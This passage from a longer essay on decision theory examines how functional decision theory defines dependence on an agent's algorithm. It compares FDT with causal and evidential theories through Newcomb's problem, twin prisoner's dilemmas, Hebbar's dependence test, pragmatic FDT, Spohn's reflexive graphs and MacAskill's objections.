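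A critic replied that the original definition already covers this predictor. Suppose the predictor has watched an agent play 100 times and forecasts one-boxing if she took one box in more than half of those games. It has no model of her, but she ran her own decision function in every game. The critic therefore draws arrows from that function to her 100 earlier choices, which the predictor counted, and to her present choice. If the function returns "one-box", she took one box in the past, box B is full, and she gets $1,000,000. If it returns "two-box", she gets $1,000. The critic argues that a decision function can't affect anything unless something computes at least part of it, so every case that passes the new test should already fall under the old definition.

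An agent who knows how this predictor works can do better still. Soares pointed out to the critic that such an agent could take only Box B slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise. Box B would always be full, and the agent's average winnings would approach $1,000,500.

The test's author accepted that the original definition was broader than the one criticised, but still thought the new test gave a clearer answer for an agent who can change her strategy. Suppose she has taken one box 100 times and wants to outwit the predictor in game 101. The forecast will be "one-box" whatever she does now, so she can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. On the source-code test, this forecast doesn't depend on her present choice, because new code would break the correlation. The critic answered that the two definitions agree here too, because neither implies full dependence if her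 code changes or if her strategy takes the record of earlier games as an input.

The verdict depends on the input to the agent's function. If that input is identical in every game, she performs the same computation each time, and the critic's graph is right. If she can see that this is game 101, her choice has its own node, and the forecast depends only on what she did at other nodes.

The test's result also depends on when the imagined programmer acts. Suppose a predictor scans an agent on Monday and the agent faces the boxes on Wednesday. If the programmer installs her code on Sunday, the forecast depends on the code, and one-boxing code is best. If the programmer installs it on Tuesday, the forecast is already fixed, and two-boxing code earns $1,000 more. A causal decision theorist can accept both answers, for the same reason that she can bind herself to one-boxing before the forecast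 if she has the chance, but take both boxes after it if she is not bound. The test favours one-boxing only if we already have a reason to place the choice of code before the scan.

A similar difficulty arises when two robots with the same code play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. If the programmer can replace the code in only one of them, the other will act as before, and the new code should defect. If the programmer writes a single program for both, it should cooperate. To know which comparison is right, we must already know whether the two robots count as one agent, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

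### Finding the direction of dependence

In FDT's graphs, an arrow runs from the agent's decision function to the forecast. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar (2026) proposes deriving such arrows from the agent's probabilities, much as statisticians infer causes from data. The idea is that causal structure affects which variables carry information about which others.

A companion essay, *A simple rule for causation* (Hebbar, 2026), gives a simple version of the method. If some third variable is related to A but independent of B, then A is not upstream of B. For example, someone's laziness on a given day affects whether he carries an umbrella but is unrelated to the rain, so carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Conversely, it should be impossible to find anything that is related to rain but not to umbrellas. If a long search finds no such thing, we can be moderately confident that rain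 is upstream of carrying an umbrella.

The same reasoning works for logical facts as long as the agent is uncertain about them. Suppose a predictor's program copies the output of an agent's function, except that it always returns "two-box" if a certain digit of π is 0. An observer hasn't looked up the digit, which she thinks has a 10% chance of being 0, and she thinks the agent is equally likely to take one box or two. Her probabilities are:

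| What she learns about the digit | Chance that the agent's function returns "one-box" | Chance that the forecast is "one-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 45% |
| It is 0 | 50% | 0% |
| It is not 0 | 50% | 50% |

The digit is related to the forecast and independent of the agent's output. By Hebbar's rule, the forecast is not upstream of the output.

If the observer learns that the forecast was "two-box", she thinks there is only about a 9% chance that the agent's function returned "one-box". If she then learns that the digit is 0, this chance rises to 50%, because the digit accounts for the forecast. If she learns that the digit is not 0, it falls to zero. The digit and the function's output were independent before she learned the forecast, but are related once she knows it. We would expect this if both influence the forecast, so it is a further clue that they do.

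To test the other direction, the observer needs something that bears on the agent's output. Suppose the agent's reasoning includes a long sum, and she thinks the agent is 90% likely to take one box if the result is even and 10% likely if it is odd. The chance of a "one-box" forecast is then 81% if the result is even and 9% if it is odd. The sum is related to both the output and the forecast, as it should be if the output is upstream of the forecast.

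If a predictor who tests for a gene replaces the program, the sum still bears on what the agent will do but carries no information about her genes. Her output is therefore not upstream of the gene test, and she should take both boxes. The rule distinguishes the program from the gene test without requiring an account of what makes two algorithms the same.

The rule can fail if the gene is the only thing that influences her choice. Then everything related to her output is also related to the test result, and the rule would wrongly place her output upstream of her genes. Hebbar acknowledges this exception and notes more generally that no pattern among three variables can rule out a common cause. One can only keep looking for a variable that separates the two.

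Links that cancel out are another exception. A good thermostat responds to a room's current temperature and thereby controls the temperature an hour later. But because it works well, the two temperatures are unrelated, and the rule would imply that the thermostat has no effect. The same thing can happen in the π example. Suppose the program reverses its forecast when the digit is 0, instead of always returning "two-box". An observer who thinks the agent is equally likely to take one box or two will give a "one-box" forecast a probability of 50% whatever the digit is, so the digit appears unrelated to the forecast and gives no clue about direction. If she had thought the agent 80% likely to take one box, the digit would have been informative again. The observer's opinions therefore partly determine what the rule can detect, even when the programs stay the same.

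### Setting a logical fact

An agent who has a graph still needs a way to suppose that her function returned something else. Hebbar introduces this difficulty with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who reliably predicts what people will do finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Being rescued is worth 1,000 to her, and paying costs 1.

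She is now in town, deciding whether to pay. If she sets the output of her function to "pay", the driver rescues her and she ends up with 999. If she sets it to "refuse", he leaves her in the desert with nothing. But if she holds fixed her observation that she is in town, refusing is worth 1,000 and paying is worth 999.

On a graph of logical facts, an agent may already have observed something downstream of her decision. Hebbar asks separately whether she should forget that observation when she sets the decision node, and whether she should cut the arrows leading into the node. The first question doesn't arise in causal decision theory (CDT), because an act's effects lie in the future and the agent can't have observed them yet.

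| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the node | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays the driver |
| Leave those arrows in place | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays the driver |

The lower left entry is evidential decision theory (EDT). Hebbar is unsure whether to cut the arrows, but guesses that FDT is the upper right entry.

Cutting the arrows into an agent's decision matters in a logical version of XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either burn $10 or soon die, but not both. Burning the money does not affect whether she dies. If she cuts the arrows into her decision, she keeps the money. If she leaves them in place, the proof still connects the two events, and she burns the money. Hebbar doubts that an agent could ever be in this position without her death depending in some way on whether she burns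 the money.

For exact copies, the choice makes no difference, because their outputs are a single logical fact. Hebbar imagines a deterministic agent simulated three times in identical circumstances. Each run can press a button at a cost of $1, and the agent receives $1,000 if at least two runs press it. If she sets the shared output to "press", she gets $997. A CDT agent treats the other two runs' outputs as fixed, so she gains nothing by pressing if neither of them presses or if both do. Pressing would help only if exactly one of them pressed, which can't happen when all three runs are identical, so she never presses.

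Near-copies are a harder case. Suppose two agents share most of their reasoning, but each has a quirk that depends on a different digit of π. Each digit is related to its own agent's output but not to the other's, so neither output is upstream of the other. The outputs are related only through the shared reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, if the first agent cuts the arrows into her own output, the second agent's choice doesn't change, so she defects. If she leaves the arrows in place, she cooperates. She also cooperates if she treats the shared reasoning as her decision node, because both outputs depend on it. She can learn from the probabilities how the nodes are related, but not which of them is her decision.

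### Probabilities for facts one already knows

This method needs uncertainty. An agent who has already worked out that her function returns "one-box" gives that fact a probability of 1, and nothing she learns can then appear related to it. Hebbar considers three ways round the problem:

- The agent could return to an earlier state of her beliefs, before she knew the answer. Few models of reasoning include a way to do this.
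- She could use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, and consult the probabilities from an earlier step.
- She could compare proofs. Two facts would count as related if their shortest proofs share structure, so that having one proof makes the other easier to write.

Comparing proofs works even when the agent already knows both facts. Hebbar would extend it to informal arguments, since people are often confident of things they can't prove. In the discussion of the essay, a reader asks how this approach could detect negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, since a proof of one fact can't make another harder to prove.

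In Hebbar's full procedure, the agent starts with an informal guess at the right graph, checks whether her probabilities fit it, and revises it until they do. Hebbar says that a proper formal version would have to do without the guess. In the current version, someone must choose which logical facts to put on the graph before the test can provide any information about how they are connected.

An agent who chooses for several processes at once must also avoid counting them twice. Suppose experimenters toss a fair coin, wake a volunteer once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory between awakenings. On one common view, she should think tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, because tails involves twice as many awakenings. Each time she wakes, she can accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she treats her decision as settling every awakening,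 she expects to win $2 on tails and values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, a gain of about 33 cents. This counts the second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and again in her winnings. Heads and tails are equally likely, and she loses $3 on heads and wins $2 on tails, so she actually loses an average of 50 cents per experiment.

Hebbar's remedy is for the agent never to update her probabilities on observations, though she may still update them on logical arguments. She then has to treat a sum done in her head differently from the same sum done on a calculator, because reading the display is an observation. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly".

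### Pragmatic functional decision theory

A proposal from 2026 called pragmatic FDT gives up on a general definition of sameness. Two algorithms count as equivalent if the agent can actually construct the equivalence. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth. This is her baseline.
2. She searches the world for processes that are likely to match her own decision process under some relabelling.
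3. For each match, she finds the input-output map that would be best if the matching process followed it too. She weights this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as it does in the baseline.
4. She adopts the match with the highest expected utility if it beats the baseline. If none does, she follows CDT.

The relabelling is an isomorphism, which the proposal defines as follows:

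```
g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹
```

Here *f* is the agent's map from inputs to outputs, *g* is the other process's map, and φ translates from the agent's notation into the other's. Suppose a predictor's machine receives a description of Newcomb's problem in French and prints 1 for one box or 2 for both. To find out what it will print, we translate the French into English (φ⁻¹), see what the agent would do (*f*), and translate her answer into a number (φ). If the result matches what the machine prints for every input, the machine computes the same function as the agent up to relabelling. An ordinary calculator and one that reverses the sign of every answer also compute the same function as each other up to relabelling.

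A partial match can be enough. Two calculators can match even if one has a key that the other lacks, and an agent who faces her twin in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know only that they will both cooperate or both defect. But the match must be exploitable, meaning that she can gain by acting on it. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters do best if both pursue a stag, but each risks going hungry by pursuing it alone. If CDT already leads an agent and her copy to hunt the stag, she gains nothing from knowing that they match.

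The agent must also be able to carry out the map she picks. A hitchhiker would like to seem completely trustworthy, but she may be a poor liar. Her best option might be to concentrate on her gratitude until she is really willing to pay.

### Finding a match

The proposal lists methods for finding matches, running roughly from the cheapest and most certain to the most expensive and least certain:

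1. The agent looks for near-exact copies and faithful simulations of herself.
2. She looks for the same code on other machines, and checks that differences in timing, hardware or the size of numbers they can handle don't spoil the match.
3. She looks for different code that does the same job, such as two sorting programs or two chess engines that always pick the same move.
4. She looks for partial agreement in behaviour. Thermostats from rival firms may both turn the heating on below a set temperature although they share no circuitry.
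5. If she can't see inside a process, she feeds it a wide range of inputs and tries to find one on which it differs from her.
6. If someone claims to be a predictor, she checks the record, using randomised trials to rule out a superficial correlation.

A test that requires only a relabelling is too easy to pass. If a process receives only one input, we can match it with any other process by choosing a suitable φ. For example, a plaque that reads "two-box" matches an agent who takes one box if φ swaps the two answers. The match is useless to her because the plaque would still read "two-box" if she took both boxes, and the same φ would no longer match them. In the third step, the agent assumes that φ stays the same while she considers different maps for *f*, so *g* changes with *f*.

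Some of the methods on the list don't support that assumption, because an agent can use them to find two processes that agree without being able to control one by choosing for the other. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond to a low offer in the same way, and an agent could confirm this by observing them. But if one decides to accept low offers from now on, the other will probably carry on refusing them. Likewise, adjusting one firm's thermostat doesn't change its rival's.

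Pragmatic FDT makes this distinction in its treatment of genes. If a predictor uses a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing, the agent takes both boxes, because she could establish a match only by seeing the gene change with her decision. This requires the same dependence that FDT's graphs were supposed to represent. The proposal doesn't define that dependence, but randomised trials could provide evidence of it, as they could for the source-code test.

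### How probable a match has to be

The third step gives a simple formula for Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor's process is linked to the agent's decision. If it isn't linked, the contents of box B don't depend on what she does. Let *b* be the average payoff from one-boxing in that case.

| | Linked (probability *p*) | Not linked (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
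| One-box | $1,000,000 | *b* |
| Two-box | $1,000 | *b* + $1,000 |

One-boxing gains $999,000 if there is a link and loses $1,000 if there isn't:

```
gain from one-boxing = 999,000p − 1,000(1 − p)
                     = 1,000,000p − 1,000
```

This is positive when *p* is greater than 0.001, so a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand that the predictor is linked to her is enough.

The twin prisoner's dilemma gives the same threshold, because cooperating also gains $999,000 if the twins are linked and loses $1,000 if they aren't.

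Lewis's threshold for a conflict between CDT and EDT, a reliability of 0.5005, is equivalent to a threshold of 0.001 for *p*, the probability of a link. Without a link, the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so it matches one of her two options and not the other, and its reliability averaged over both is 0.5. With a link, its reliability is 1. The overall reliability is therefore *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*), or 0.5 + *p*/2, which equals 0.5005 when *p* is 0.001. Pragmatic FDT still differs from EDT, because a correlated gene raises the reliability without raising *p*.

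Because the threshold is so low, her choice depends almost entirely on which possible links she considers. In the second step, she looks for matches that are likely to be real. A match with a 1% probability is unlikely to be real, but acting on it would gain her $9,000 on average. The procedure sets no probability below which she can ignore a match. The proposal's advice that she should usually take both boxes against a perceptive human is therefore hard to reconcile with the formula, unless she is almost certain that his impression of her doesn't depend on her decision.

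The fourth step can also lead to a bad choice if the agent follows it literally, because she evaluates each match separately. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.3% chance that a simulator will fill box B if she takes one box, and a 1% chance that another simulator will fine her $1,000,000 for doing so. Considered alone, the first match favours one-boxing by 0.003 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $2,000. The second is not exploitable, because she can avoid the fine by taking both boxes, which CDT already recommends. She therefore adopts the first match and takes one box, although the expected fine is $10,000. She could avoid this mistake by weighing all the possible matches together, as in an ordinary expected utility calculation.

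### When the search goes wrong

Pragmatic FDT doesn't claim to work in every case. Once the agent has found a match, she acts as though she could set *f* and the matching process together without changing anything else. A predictor can defeat this by rewarding her for choosing the option she ranks second. If the reward makes that option her favourite, it is no longer second, and the reward moves to another option. The problem arises because the predictor responds to how she ranked the maps, while she evaluates each map by its consequences.

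Other failures arise when the search for a match affects whether there is one. Finding a match might require an agent to prove that her own reasoning is consistent, which a consistent system of the usual kind can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Finding another might amount to proving that she will take an inferior action, like the spurious proof that led Slepnev's agent to take $5 instead of $10. A match could even exist if and only if she can't find it. An agent who assumed that she could find every match would run into contradictions in cases like these.

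The author's answer is to limit the search. Fixed standards for accepting a match should stop the agent before she derives a contradiction from supposing that she takes an option she will reject. CDT offers similar protection, because an agent who treats her act as independent of its causes never has to ask how those causes could have produced a different act.

When the search finds nothing, the agent falls back on CDT, even if a match exists. Her choice therefore depends partly on how well she can search, as with Nesov's proof-searching agent.

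## Correlation without a shared algorithm

An agent who follows pragmatic functional decision theory (FDT) has to search for a process that matches her own decision process. If she followed evidential decision theory (EDT), she would need only the probability that a twin or predictor acts a certain way given each choice she might make. It wouldn't matter what explains the correlation.

### Evidence in place of sameness

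Suppose an agent plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against partners who resemble her less and less. The match probabilities below are invented, and the payoffs are those of the original case.

| Partner | Probability of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Copy made a year ago | 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| Like-minded sibling | 80% | $800,000 | $201,000 |
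| Slightly like-minded stranger | 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| Any other stranger | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An EDT agent cooperates with everyone except the last partner. She doesn't have to decide where a copy becomes a near-copy, because the values change smoothly from row to row. She can ignore her partner's programming language and estimate the probability of a match from past games. She also doesn't need counterpossibles. As long as she is unsure what she will do, each option has some probability, and she can ask what else would probably be true if she took it.

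EDT also makes cases about distant copies less mysterious. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a set of comments on an essay by Joe Carlsmith, discusses his sense that it is something like magic for an agent to be able to write on a whiteboard light-years away by writing on her own. An EDT agent doesn't need this power. She is confident that the distant board will show whatever she writes on hers, so she writes what she would most like to learn is on both.

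In a thought experiment from the proposal for pragmatic FDT, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice, runs the same forecast again after she has chosen, and then looks at what she did. Over hundreds of rounds, all three results agree. However long this record grows, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) gives both forecasts the same probabilities whether she considers one-boxing or two-boxing, because her act causes neither forecast. An EDT agent, by contrast, learns from the record as any onlooker would.

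EDT still faces two difficulties. The first is that a correlation may disappear once an agent takes into account what she knows about herself, as in the tickle defence. The second affects agents that can work out their own choices in advance. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, raises it in the discussion of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). If a computer program has already proved that it will take one box, two-boxing has a probability of zero, so ordinary conditional probability cannot be used to work out what would follow from it.

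In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) claims that EDT has a further advantage in the smoking lesion problem. EDT agents are less likely to smoke, so they should be healthier on average. But this follows only if people who accept EDT are less likely to have the lesion. If one person in ten has it regardless of which theory they follow, EDT and FDT agents get cancer equally often, and FDT agents also get the $1,000 benefit of smoking.

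### A decision that causes the forecast

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify one-boxing without treating every correlation as a reason to act. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 and still considers himself a causal decision theorist.

He begins with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the money doesn't depend on whether she then drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and if she can foresee this, it is hard to see how she could intend to.

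Spohn's solution puts the agent's decision state on the graph as a variable separate from her act. Her decision state consists of the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. If she decides before midnight, it causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking the next day. Deciding to drink is then worth a few hours of illness. Spohn adds that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks at noon.

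He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Ellery Eells, who proposed the tickle defence, had already put a decision state on the graph, but in a different place:

```
Eells:   Common cause ───> Decision state ───> Act
              │
              └──────────> Prediction

Spohn:   Decision state ───> Act
              │
              └────────────> Prediction
```

On Eells's graph, some unknown factor affects the agent's act only through her decision state. Since she knows her decision state, the tickle defence applies, and she should take both boxes. On Spohn's graph, her decision state is the common cause, so deciding to take one box makes a full box more likely through ordinary causation, forward in time.

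Spohn calls graphs of this kind reflexive because an agent who uses one reflects on her own decision. To compare his graph with the usual one, he removes the decision state and asks which arrows should remain. Removing a common cause normally leaves an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one, to show that they are still related. Here that arrow would run from the prediction to the act, and the CDT agent would cut it when she intervened on her act. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the missing common cause and not a sign of backward causation. He argues that an effect of the decision state might come before or after the act, and that this difference in timing is no reason to keep one connection and discard the other.

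A two-boxer could accept the premise and discard both. If a decision state causes a later event by a route that bypasses the act, then the act doesn't influence that event either. The two sides disagree about whether the agent chooses her act or her decision state, and CDT and FDT differ in a similar way on a mechanised causal graph.

Spohn supports his view with a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, whether or not the person smokes. He says a rational person who knew this would not have the desire and would not smoke. He agrees with other causal decision theorists that she may as well smoke if a gene causes both the desire and the cancer.

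Spohn also identifies a weak point in his account. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may first hear about the boxes long after the prediction, but her decision state can't have caused the prediction unless she already had it when the prediction was made. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates. He thinks people can have a commitment they have never thought about, just as they believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question.

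His graph supports one-boxing in fewer cases than FDT does. An agent's decision state has no effect on a twin in a sealed room, so the agent has no reason to cooperate. If the twins think alike because of their upbringing, that upbringing plays the role of Eells's common cause, and both should defect.

### Predictors who know only the agent's nationality

FDT faces the opposite complaint, that it recommends one-boxing too rarely. MacAskill points out that a predictor can forecast someone's choice without running anything like her algorithm. The predictor might rely only on where she is from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It might instead know how she has acted before, or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind.

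A predictor only has to do slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors don't run the agent's algorithm. FDT seems to treat their success as a mere statistical correlation and recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT. Counting similar algorithms as well as identical ones doesn't help, because someone who knows only a person's nationality isn't running a similar algorithm either. A defender could insist that the forecast still subjunctively depends on the agent's decision, but MacAskill replies that nobody can assess this claim without an account of subjunctive dependence, and he calls FDT a "promissory note" until there is one.

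These predictors are less of a problem for FDT than they first appear, because an EDT agent often takes both boxes too. Suppose half the players are Scottish, 90% of Scots and 10% of English players take one box, and the predictor fills box B for every Scot and nobody else. The predictor is right 90% of the time. What an EDT agent should do depends on whether she knows her nationality:

| What she knows | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
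|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know her nationality | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| She is Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She is English | $0 | $1,000 |

A reader of MacAskill's critique points out that no English player ever leaves with the million, so an English player's taking one box can't be evidence that he will. EDT and FDT disagree only if the agent doesn't know her nationality, perhaps because she was adopted. EDT then recommends one-boxing, while FDT still recommends two-boxing.

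The green box is similar. If the agent sees the paint and knows it means the predictor expects her to take both boxes, she already knows that box B is empty, and under both theories she should take the $1,000. Past conduct is harder to classify because it may be the output of the same decision function.

Demski suggests that defenders of FDT should accept two-boxing against these weak predictors. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's act is evidence about the forecast, from functional ones, in which the forecast depends on the output of her function. If both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, her choice gives her no more evidence about it, but FDT still recommends one-boxing, so the problem is functional but not evidential. Demski finds it natural that other problems would be evidential but not functional. He concedes that FDT seems to recommend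 two-boxing more often than its supporters would like.

MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing does not seem to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation or uses some other method.

The nationality case suggests that it sometimes does. One of the main arguments for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich. With the nationality predictor, one-boxers do leave with far more on average, but only because most of them are Scottish. Among both the Scots and the English, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. This doesn't happen with an accurate simulator, because there is no known group of players in which two-boxers regularly find the million.

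MacAskill's charge also applies only when the agent knows how the predictor works. In the usual version of the problem, she knows only its track record. Since a chance of a link above one in a thousand is enough to justify one-boxing, an FDT agent would take both boxes only if she were almost sure that the predictor relied on something like nationality. This preserves one-boxing in the original problem, but she still has to know what it means for a forecast to depend on her decision.

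### Reading dependence as conditional expectation

FDT could use the evidential theorist's probabilities to explain dependence. The agent supposes she has learned what her algorithm returns and asks how much she would then expect to get. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into a different theory, updateless EDT, which recommends the act that would have seemed the best evidence of a good outcome before the agent observed anything.

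Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at whether someone has the gene. If an agent learned that her algorithm returns "one-box", she would think it less likely that she had the gene and more likely that box B was full. Updateless EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, whereas FDT is supposed to recommend two-boxing. For the same reason, updateless EDT recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

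A defender of FDT could treat the agent's output as evidence only about other algorithms. Lung cancer is not an algorithm, so the agent could ignore what her choice suggests about it and smoke. Bentham's Bulldog responds by changing the case so that the lesion does no harm by itself. Instead, an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion, and if she does, it damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. This algorithm's output is correlated with hers, so under the amended rule she should not smoke. Yet she has no more influence over this algorithm than she had over the original lesion.

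One reader replies that FDT doesn't have to rely on statistics. Imagine that an agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue room. The twin's program is a translation of hers into a language that differs only in swapping capital and small letters. She can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that her program cooperates in the red room. There is then a complete record of the steps by which it reaches that answer.
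2. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record, every step is still valid. So her program also cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating the program doesn't change what it does. So her twin cooperates.

The same reasoning applies if she supposes that her program defects, so she compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. She can't similarly derive anything about a gene, or about an algorithm whose only input is a lesion, from her own output. The derivation therefore separates the twin from the lesion-checking algorithm, as FDT requires. But it works only for partners whose behaviour she can derive from her own. Bentham's Bulldog already makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated, so a twin who is merely similar to her is still a problem.

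Hebbar's method handles imperfect matches better than updateless EDT does, because it uses several probabilities instead of one. It would separate the agent's output from the lesion-checking algorithm, just as it separates her output from a gene test, unless the lesion is the only influence on her choice.

Demski's comments give the objection some support. He says that work on logical inductors has so far produced only an evidential kind of conditional, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in others.

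Bentham's Bulldog also describes a predictor that runs a simulation, which is wrong about exactly those people whose gene doesn't match their choice, so the simulation and the gene test give the same forecast for each person. According to the post, FDT recommends two-boxing against the gene test and one-boxing against the simulation. Two readers say that FDT recommends two-boxing against both. One reasons that if the simulation fails exactly when the gene test does, FDT's recommendation must not affect the simulation's result.

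Whether the readers are right depends on whether the two methods would still agree if players decided differently. Suppose a player has the one-boxing gene and takes one box, so both forecasts are correct. If she had decided to take both boxes, the gene test would still have forecast "one-box", but a working simulation would have forecast "two-box". If the methods agree only about the choices people actually make, FDT recommends one-boxing against the simulation. If they would have agreed whatever she had decided, the simulation was following her gene rather than her decision, and the readers' answer is correct.

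### Small steps from a lesion to a predictor

An FDT agent treats a lesion and a simulator differently. MacAskill gives two versions of the objection that no sharp line separates them.

In one version, a physical condition S makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to be in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing, as it would with a lesion. Now suppose that S affects the box through another agent, who looks at S, concludes that the player will take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend one-boxing, since the agent is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that the recommendation should depend so much on how S affects the box, and he asks what FDT would recommend if the agent only partly understood what it was doing.

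An editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that S is still upstream of the player's decision on the simplest graph. The intermediary learns only about S, like a predictor who looks at a gene, so FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. This fits MacAskill's treatment of the nationality predictor better than his presumption does, because he assumes there that a prediction alone is not enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing.

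The other version is harder to answer. It uses a long series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated, until it is a full predictor that reasons about the player. FDT recommends two-boxing at the beginning of the series and one-boxing at the end, so somewhere a tiny change in the physical make-up of S must reverse the advice. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

Several readers reply that every theory of choice has sudden reversals. If one of two hotels slowly raises its price, at some point a traveller will switch to the other. Demski applies the point to CDT, whose recommendation can reverse when a small physical change alters what causes what. CDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it recommends one-boxing if someone connects box B to a thin wire that destroys the million when the agent also takes the other box.

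The wire is a better comparison than the hotels, because connecting it changes which option is better, and by a large margin, whereas the two hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches. We accept the reversal because we can see what the wire does. MacAskill asks what similar difference there could be between two neighbouring versions of S.

Pragmatic FDT offers an answer, which is that the advice changes when the agent gains or loses a connection she can exploit. Its author thinks MacAskill has understated the number of reversals, and describes a series of increasingly capable predictors:

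| Predictor | What the agent should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows only her nationality | Take both boxes | Her nationality doesn't change with her decision |
| A perceptive person relying on instinct | Usually take both boxes | The person's impression follows her decision only loosely |
| A full simulator | Take one box | The simulated choice changes with hers |
| A full simulator, when she can tell whether she is being simulated | Take one box in the simulation and both in reality | The simulated choice no longer has to match her real one |

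One possible explanation in the proposal is that Scots take one box because they follow something like FDT and the predictor rewards anyone who belongs to a group of FDT agents. A Scot who keeps taking one box is then overestimating the predictor. She would do better to take both boxes, since it will predict one-boxing from her anyway. An English player could benefit from faking a Scottish accent only if the accent fooled the predictor, and the forecast would then depend on accent, which she can choose, instead of nationality.

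These cases give a reason for each reversal, but a nationality test and a simulator obviously differ in what an agent can exploit. MacAskill's series places processes between them, each so similar to the next that no one could identify the first with a connection the agent could use.

### When the link comes in degrees

An agent who is unsure whether a process is linked to her decision can weigh both possibilities. Suppose a series of 1,000 machines ranges from a lesion to a full simulator, and each machine matches people's choices 99% of the time. The last machine is certainly linked to her decision, and if one machine is linked, so are all later ones. She has no idea which machine is the first linked one, so she gives each the same probability of being it. The probability that machine *n* is linked is then *n*/1,000.

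If a machine is linked, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing. If it isn't, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. So:

```
gain from one-boxing = 979,000 × n/1,000 − 1,000 × (1 − n/1,000)
                     = 980n − 1,000
```

The gain is −$20 for the first machine and $960 for the second. The advice still changes, but the value of one-boxing rises by only $980 at each step. An agent who switched one machine too early or too late would lose very little, like the traveller choosing between hotels.

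The weighting also moves the agent's switch to one-boxing up to the second machine in the series, although that machine is barely distinguishable from a lesion and she thinks there is a 99.8% chance that it isn't linked to her. Her choices are now close to those of EDT, which recommends one-boxing throughout if she has no other evidence about the forecast.

The gain from one-boxing changes gradually across the machines only while the agent is uncertain which ones are linked. If each machine is either linked or not, and she learns that machine 600 is the first linked one, the gain jumps from −$1,000 at machine 599 to $979,000 at machine 600. MacAskill's objection concerns this underlying difference, so it applies in full again once she knows where the difference lies.

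In *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate*, a reader raises the related problem of two functions that are correlated but not equivalent. One suggestion is to model this as uncertainty about whether they are equivalent. This fails when an agent knows that a near-copy differs from her on one input in a thousand, because the probability of equivalence is then zero, even if the copy is 99.9% likely to match her on the problem they both face. She should therefore weigh the chance of a match on that problem. The reply in the discussion is that input-output maps don't explain how she could learn this chance, because people predict a predictor by considering what computation it might be running.

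Alternatively, dependence itself can come in degrees. Let *d* be how much the probability of a full box would rise if the agent's function returned "one-box" instead of "two-box". The gain from one-boxing is $1,000,000 × *d* − $1,000. If small changes in a machine make only small changes in *d*, the gain also changes gradually, even for an agent who knows exactly how the machine works.

Demski gives an example of partial dependence in his reply about nationality. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale helps to explain why they take both boxes. If a Scottish agent who read it imagines deciding to take one box, she might also imagine the other readers doing so. He adds that a change of 10 percentage points may be too small to alter the forecast. If the predictor goes by what most Scots do, a rise in one-boxing from 45% to 55% would fill the box, but a rise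 from 20% to 30% would not. If the agent thinks the share before the rise is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 50%, the rise has a one in three chance of carrying it past half. So *d* is about 0.33, and one-boxing gains her more than $330,000.

Partial dependence would answer the discontinuity objection, but the calculation requires the 10% figure as an input. To get that figure, Demski has to suppose that the other readers' choices would change with the agent's while those of the remaining Scots would not. An EDT agent could estimate from a survey how closely the readers' choices correlate with hers. An FDT agent also has to know how much of that correlation would remain if her function had returned a different answer.

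## Whether there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs

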